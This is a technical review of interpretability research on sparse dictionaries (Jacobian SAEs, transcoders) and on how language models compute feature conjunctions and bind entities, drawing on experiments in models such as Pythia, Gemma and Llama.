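The two scores disagree because Staircase SAEs have larger dictionaries. Two ordinary dictionaries of 512 features have 262,144 possible connections. Around an MLP layer, a Staircase pair has twice as many, so its relative score would be 50% better even with the same area. Around the last transformer block, the Staircase dictionaries have 2,048 and 2,560 features, which gives 20 times as many possible connections as the ordinary pair. The Staircase area there was more than twice that of ordinary SAEs, but the relative score still improved by 89% because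 it divides the area by the number of possible connections.

Fillingham and colleagues warn that inactive features can improve the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. For someone who can inspect only a fixed number of connections, the absolute score seems more useful, because it compares dictionaries when the same number of connections is kept in each. On GPT-2 small, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 39%, but this doesn't show whether the absolute score improved.

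Staircase SAEs mostly simplify the connections of pass-through features. This makes a circuit easier to read but reveals little about how a layer combines several features into a new one.

### Sparsity in the model's own neurons

An MLP layer has a natural set of units, its hidden neurons. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the Jacobian of this step is diagonal, and therefore sparse, even in a random model. A trained model might also need only a few of its neurons for a particular task.

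Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, although the model has about 459,000 at each token position. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

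Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, those comparisons used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of its hidden neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Second, they ranked units with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier, and got smaller circuits.

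No dictionary produced this sparsity, so it must come from the model and the task. However, the experiment counts neurons on one narrow task, while a JSAE's Jacobian measures connections between features on ordinary text. A model could use few neurons for each task and still have dense connections overall.

If neurons are already good units, some dictionary features may match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both point in nearly the same directions as a single neuron's. About two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Their share of all feature activations rose from 58% to 83%.

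They also measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP layer's, treating each matrix as one long vector. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the layer's squared derivatives that a rescaled transcoder Jacobian could account for, which is about 9% for the neuron features and 0.25% for the rest. In late layers, keeping only the layer's most active neurons matched the real Jacobian at least as well as the trained transcoder did.

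JSAEs do not have this problem, because their Jacobians come from the real MLP layer. But the features could still be partly arbitrary, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for transcoders show how large the arbitrary part can be. When they trained two transcoders with 32,000 features from different random starting points, only about 9,800 features appeared in both, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number shared rose only to about 22,000.

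Initialization also influenced which features the transcoders learned. In TopK transcoders, features that did not match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random initial directions. Initializing features to neuron directions raised the share that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, without worsening the training loss. In transcoders with a different activation rule, most active features moved well away from their initial directions, so the effect depends on the training method.

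A similar experiment would be useful for JSAEs. One could train several pairs from different starting points and check which strong connections appear every time. A connection that appears in only one run is unlikely to be a distinct part of the model's computation.

Dictionary features that don't match neurons can still give clearer labels for activations than neurons do, even if they are a worse guide to how the layer computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units in Gemma 3 4B that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. This almost never happened for neurons. They also found features for the colour red that combined two to four neurons, each of which also responded to other things.

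### Moving a computation into the dictionary

The crosscoder penalty can hide a conjunction by encouraging a single feature for "red square". The Jacobian penalty creates a similar incentive. At (1,1), the gate g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) adds 4 to the penalty, 2 for each input. If the input dictionary instead has one unit-length feature along the sum of the two directions, there is only one connection, with slope 2√2, so the gate adds about 2.8. The combined feature also takes up one of the 32 active places instead of two.

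In the Jacobian, the output feature "red square" would now look like a copy of an input feature. But the AND would still exist in the input encoder, where the TopK cutoff can let the combined feature through only when both red and square are present.

A dictionary can't have a combined feature for every conjunction, because it has room for only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Training would most likely produce combined features for common pairs and leave rare ones as interactions between features. To find hidden conjunctions, one could remove the "red" part from the activation itself and run the real layer without re-encoding the input. The layer's output should fall by half if it only copies the sum of "red" and "square", and disappear if it computes the gate.

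Dictionaries can also make simple computations look complicated. Suppose a later feature depends on whether the text mentions an animal, but the earlier dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other species. The later feature then has hundreds of connections instead of one. Counting connections separately for each token would not reveal this, because most texts mention only a few species.

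A particular list of connections always depends partly on the dictionary. But the model limits how few connections any dictionary can have at a given reconstruction quality, and this limit is a better candidate for a property of the model. The random-weights control would be more convincing if it compared this limit between trained and random models, using a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

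### Weak connections or none

A Jacobian penalty makes many entries small but not exactly zero, so anyone drawing a circuit still has to choose a cutoff. Many weak connections can also add up to a large effect. An alternative is to train dictionaries that work with most of their connections removed.

An early experiment on Pythia-70M does this with sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder's features read the activation at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. In this version, each later feature's score is a weighted sum of earlier features' coefficients. A learned mask, which is the same for every token, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with and without the mask, and agreement between the two, to keep the sparse version close to the original model's computation. The method still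 takes attention patterns and normalisation from the original model.

Reconstruction improved with more connections, and many features and connections made sense on inspection. But the run examined most closely had a median of about 100 connections per feature, and clear gains in interpretability probably require fewer than 20. Many features never became active, and reconstruction was poor even without the mask because errors accumulated from layer to layer.

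The masked transcoder is a stricter test of sparsity than a JSAE because it has to reconstruct activations using only the connections it keeps. A JSAE can have few strong dependencies without showing that those alone are enough to reconstruct the activations. But the masked transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers, so its exact sparsity is a property of the replacement, and the original model might compute the same outputs differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some evidence for this concern in two ordinary cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this result preliminary, but it suggests that some connections across layers may not exist in the original model.

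## Are the interactions found the combinations that binding needs?

A search for conjunctions is only worthwhile if features have effects on a model's behaviour that do not add up. Ma and colleagues estimated how large these non-additive effects are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token position and removed a random subset of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a score, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. They did this for 384 subsets, used 256 of them to fit a prediction that adds up one effect per feature, and used the other 128 to measure how much of the variance in the score this prediction missed.

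The table gives the median percentage missed, over 1,000 prompts for each entry.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
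| Comparing numbers | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Separate effects thus explain between 92% and 98.5% of the variance. These figures understate the role of conjunctions, because an additive prediction can approximate an AND fairly well. Suppose the score is 1 when the model keeps both of two features and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction is ¾ for both features, ¼ for one and −¼ for neither. It is always wrong by ¼, but it still explains two thirds of the variance. If all the unexplained variance in the table came from such ANDs, each with its own two features, the ANDs would account for three times that much, or about 4.5% to 25% of the total variance.

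When Ma and colleagues added an effect for every pair of features, the prediction recovered between 60% and 90% of the missing variance in most cases. Pairs therefore matter more than larger groups. But a pairwise effect can arise without a gate. The normalisation steps in the remaining layers divide the whole vector by a measure of its size, so removing any feature slightly changes the effect of all the others.

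The amount of interaction also depends on how much of the model is still to run. At layer 8 or 9, the additive prediction failed to explain 11% to 32% of the variance in the behaviours tested there. In eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer, the unexplained share was smaller at the late layer. Random rotations of the same 16 directions showed a similar decline, so part of it comes from the shorter remaining computation rather than the dictionaries. A feature at layer 8 can interact with another in any later layer, so these figures are a poor guide to how much interaction happens in any single MLP layer.

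SAE features interacted less than rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The gap ranged from large (2.2% against 12.0% for agreement in Mistral) to negligible (6.5% against 6.6% for comparing numbers in the same model). An SAE therefore tends to learn features whose effects are additive, even without a penalty on interactions.

Effects added up much less well when Ma and colleagues steered Llama with 16 published SAE features, each added at a different layer. They measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 combinations of these features. The additive prediction failed to explain 64% of the variance, and the pairwise prediction still failed to explain 39%. Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from individual answers that flip for no systematic reason. On the 100 law questions alone, the pairwise prediction did worse than the additive one. Steering also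 pushes a model outside its normal range, so this result is better evidence of how interventions combine than of how the model normally combines features.

The main experiments measured interactions only between features at the same token position. They found that interactions exist and are mostly modest, but they can't show whether the model combines a feature of one word with a feature of another.

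### What the strongest Jacobian entries connect

A JSAE is supposed to reveal the few dependencies that matter, so its largest Jacobian entries are a natural place to look for conjunctions. Farnik and colleagues ranked the feature pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M by the average size of their Jacobian entries. They chose five of the top 32 to illustrate the patterns they saw, and printed twelve short pieces of text for each.

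The published values are enough to estimate the scale-free ratio Jᵢⱼsⱼ/tᵢ, which compares the input feature's first-order contribution with the whole output coefficient. The table gives the range of this ratio over the twelve texts. The ratios are approximate because each published value is the largest in its text, so the values in one ratio may come from different tokens.

| Input feature is active on | Output feature is active on | Jacobian entry | Ratio |
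|---|---|---|---|
| The token before "'t" in words like "didn't" | The same tokens | 0.39–0.40 | 113–125% |
| "non-" | The same tokens | 0.25 | 101–109% |
| Parts of German names | The same tokens | 0.27–0.28 | 33–114% |
| Food service | The same contexts | 0.23 | 8–57% |
| "there" (weakly), and "may" or "would" after it (strongly) | Both kinds of token | 0.33 | 3–55%, mostly below 7% |

The first two pairs look like pass-through features. The input and output features are active on the same tokens, and the output coefficient is close to a constant multiple of the input coefficient. The layer may still do something useful, such as turning "the current token is 'didn'" into "the next token is ''t'", but that step requires only one input.

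A combination is more plausible for the other pairs. In most of the texts for "there", the input feature is weak and the output feature is strong, so other inputs or a constant must supply most of the output. The food-service features also leave much of the output unexplained. But the effects of these other inputs might simply add together, and the tables do not identify the inputs.

A ratio near 100% does not rule out an AND either. For the product ab, the ratio is 100% for each input. For the gate g = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) at (1,1), it is 200% for each. A plain sum of two equal inputs gives 50% for each, while a copy gives 100% for one input and about zero for the others. Listing the ratios of all 32 active inputs would separate copies from possible conjunctions, and the Jacobian already contains the necessary numbers. The list would only be a shortlist, because inputs that don't interact can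 also have high ratios. In a + b − c, with all three coefficients at 1, a and b each have a ratio of 100%. Removing a and b separately and together would show whether they interact in each case.

Farnik and colleagues found the top pairs generally interpretable, but call the problem of interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex". They had expected a pair's input coefficient, output coefficient and Jacobian entry to be correlated, but in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, the correlations were mostly around 0.1. The texts that best illustrate a connection may therefore differ from those that best illustrate either feature. Five hand-picked pairs also can't show what proportion of strong connections are copies.

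### Why the penalty may work against conjunctions

The strongest connections may well include copies because, as in the example of the gate g, one ready-made "red square" input feature adds less to the Jacobian penalty than separate "red" and "square" features do.

The incentive is not specific to ANDs. Suppose "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions and occur together with equal coefficients. A merged feature of length one then has the entry

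(J_red + J_square)/√2

for every output. Its absolute value is at most 71% of |J_red| + |J_square|, whatever the layer computes. Merging would thus lower the cost of an AND, a sum or two independent copies by at least 29%. A merged feature in a JSAE is consequently weak evidence that the layer treats its parts as a unit.

It is unclear how strongly this affects real dictionaries. TopK always keeps 32 features, so when two merge, another feature with its own Jacobian entries fills the freed place. With λ = 0.5 and k = 32, replacing two inputs to g with one lowers the loss on that token by only about 0.0006, which a slightly worse reconstruction could easily cancel. TopK alone also favors merging, since the freed place can improve the reconstruction, so merged features may be common even without a Jacobian penalty.

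A toy network with known gates could test the argument. One could choose 200 input features and set the weights of an MLP layer by hand, so that some outputs copy one feature, some add two and some compute g. One would vary how often the two inputs of each gate occur together in the training data, from chance level to almost always. One would then train several pairs of dictionaries at different penalty strengths, including zero, and check for every gate whether the input dictionary keeps the gate's two input features separate and whether the largest Jacobian entries are the ones for those features.

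If the penalty hides conjunctions, the number of merged inputs should rise with λ, most steeply for inputs that often occur together. If the number is just as high at λ = 0, TopK is the more likely cause. The sums are a control, since merging should affect them too. Newgas's small trained networks would be a harder test, because each AND in them is spread over all the neurons.

### From conjunction to binding

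Even if a JSAE passed this test and revealed every AND in a layer, it might reveal nothing about binding. A detector for "Ann and pie somewhere in the text" cannot distinguish "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" from "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam". PolySAE's combination of "star" and "coffee" in "Starbucks" and the stronger crosscoder interactions at a backdoor trigger may also reveal nothing about binding, because neither case requires a model to work out which of several objects has which property.

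An MLP layer can combine "Ann" with "pie" only after attention has brought information about both to the same token position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarizes earlier work as finding that language models do gather information about all members of a group, such as a person and the food they love, at the last member's token. An "Ann and pie" detector at that position would record a real pairing.

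But detectors take a lot of capacity to store arbitrary pairings. A thousand names and a thousand foods make a million possible pairs, and the model may have to represent any of them after reading a single sentence. Giving each group a label that works for any content takes less capacity.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models do this with binding IDs. In their account, the activations for "Pete" and "jam" both carry the label 0 in addition to their content, and those for "Ann" and "pie" carry the label 1. To find what Ann loves, the model looks up the food with her label. If a researcher swaps the stored activations of "jam" and "pie", their labels move too. The model still pairs each food with its original person because it looks foods up by label, not by position in the text.

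Under this scheme, a dictionary could have features for names, foods and labels but none for "Ann loves pie", even though the model had stored that pairing.

### How models retrieve a pairing

The label is not the whole story. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished three ways of retrieving a bound word by running a model on two prompts and copying the vector at the last token from one run into the other. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector from the second run into the first. Three answers are then informative:

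- "Jam" means that the vector carried a position. Ann came second in her prompt, and the second food in the other prompt is jam.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name "Ann", which the model then looked up in the first prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

The pointer is useful because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot reach the earlier token "Tim", so a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that already carries the word "tea". A separate check confirmed that the vector held a pointer and not the finished answer. When the word it pointed to did not occur in the first prompt, the model did not produce it.

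Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the mixture of mechanisms depended on where the group was in the list. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. For Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each candidate by adding three terms, one per mechanism. Its predicted probabilities had an average agreement of 0.95 with the model's, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for uniform guessing.

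Although a sum fits well, the mechanisms are not independent, since they strengthened or suppressed one another when they pointed to nearby groups. Retrieval also still needs conjunctions. Each term is large only for a candidate that matches what the vector specifies, and this matching is where the conjunction occurs.

Later work also places this matching in attention. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied texts in which a pairing changes partway through. A small group of attention heads passes on the updated pairing and uses it when a question comes. In Gemma models, the signal appears clearly in both the queries and the keys of these heads, but in Llama models it is mainly in the keys. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) finds that a model rereads a pairing from its source when a question requires it, instead of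 holding it in a persistent slot.

This means that there may be no single activation in which a feature dictionary could capture the complete pairing. Much of the evidence comes from copying or changing activations, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as the standard tool in research on binding. A method based on derivatives would have to agree with the results of these interventions.

### Attention scores as products of features

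An attention head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at another. Write sᵢ for the feature coefficients at the query's position, rⱼ for those at the key's position, and dᵢ and dⱼ for the feature directions. Apart from constants and reconstruction errors, the score before normalisation across positions is proportional to

Σᵢⱼ sᵢ rⱼ Gᵢⱼ, with Gᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ,

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. As in a bilinear layer, the mixed second derivative does not depend on the coefficients: with respect to sᵢ and rⱼ, it is always Gᵢⱼ.

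Binding IDs fit this form well. Suppose the query is for label 1, and G is 1 for matching labels and 0 for different ones. The token labelled 1 then gets a score of 1, and the token labelled 0 gets 0. The head has computed "the question is about group 1 AND this token belongs to group 1". One input to this AND is at the question's position and the other is at an earlier token, so no MLP layer's Jacobian contains the AND.

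Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and listed the products of query and key features that contributed most to a head's score. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The largest contributions came from two kinds of product. In one, a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. In the other, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Products that paired a feature from one kind with a feature from the other contributed little. The score was therefore approximately a sum of two separate ANDs, plus weaker ones.

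Kamath and colleagues found that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended strongly if the colour and the object fitted together, and others if they did not. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. The product of "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the scores of the first group of heads and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

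This is good evidence that a model uses a conjunction, since the products predicted an intervention that changed the answer. It is not yet evidence about binding. The model learned in training that bananas are yellow, whereas a binding task gives it a pairing it could not have known beforehand. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the applications they hope to study.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies a binding task. The prompts, given to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, describe nine objects in nine labelled boxes and ask which box holds a given object. The method has three steps.

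1. Choose a property that might drive attention, such as the order in which the objects appear.
2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, and average the results over many prompts. Do this once for boxes that match the query on this property and once for boxes that don't.
3. Subtract one table of averages from the other. The main directions of the difference show where queries and keys encode the property.

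Order usually needed only two or three dimensions, and object identity nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect. The test questions for the order directions were about objects that had not been used to find them, so those directions were not tied to particular words.

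Labels are more compact than combination detectors. A head that matches order in three dimensions can serve any objects and boxes, whereas a dictionary of combination detectors would need a feature for every object-box pair. A clear weakness of the method is that the researcher must know which property to look for. Lee and colleagues chose theirs because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found positional and lexical retrieval. The method also leaves some of the attention score unexplained in the example that Lee and colleagues break down.

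Another difficulty is that a large entry in G isn't always a meaningful conjunction, even though it is an exact second derivative. In their toy experiments, they trained single heads to match two properties at once, and could recover each property separately when the head had enough dimensions for both. In smaller heads, the two properties shared dimensions, and G contained many interactions between components that were unrelated in the task.

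Other ways of dividing up attention scores differ mainly in the units they pair. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) multiplies pairs of features to explain how a two-layer transformer continues a repeated sequence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses pairs of weight components instead of dictionary features, so it can measure both how strongly two components could interact in general and how strongly they interact on a given text.

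All of these methods explain the score more easily than the attention that results from it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that positions compete for attention, so a score matters only relative to the scores of other positions. For example, a product that adds 3 to every score leaves the attention unchanged. The formula for G is also complicated because normalisation rescales the vectors before they reach the head, and the rotary position codes in many current models make G depend on the distance between the two tokens.

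### How far derivatives have been tested on binding

Farnik and colleagues evaluated JSAEs on ordinary text, with no binding task. Lee and colleagues came much closer to testing binding, because they measured products on a task in which a model must keep nine pairings apart and confirmed the products' role by intervention. But they found the relevant directions from averages of queries and keys, not from derivatives between dictionary features. Their results support the idea that second-order structure in attention matters for binding, but don't show whether a sparse feature Jacobian of an MLP layer would reveal such structure.

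A direct test could use two prompts with the same words but different pairings, such as the sentences about Pete and Ann. At the token "pie", the model may already hold information about the person who loves pie. One could train a JSAE on the MLP layer and find the input features for "pie" and for that person at this token. Removing them separately and together would give the interaction contrast for each strongly connected output feature. A contrast near zero would mean that the layer only passes on the two pieces of information separately. A large contrast would make the output feature a candidate for a stored pairing. If it does store the pairing, removing it should impair the model's answer.

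The test also needs a comparison with labels, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable intervention. At the position of the question, it subtracts the average vector for questions about the first pair and adds the average for questions about the second, using entities that were not used to compute the averages. If this label swap changes the answer but removing the MLP layer's conjunctions does not, the model relies on labels for its pairings, and researchers should look for the relevant products in attention.
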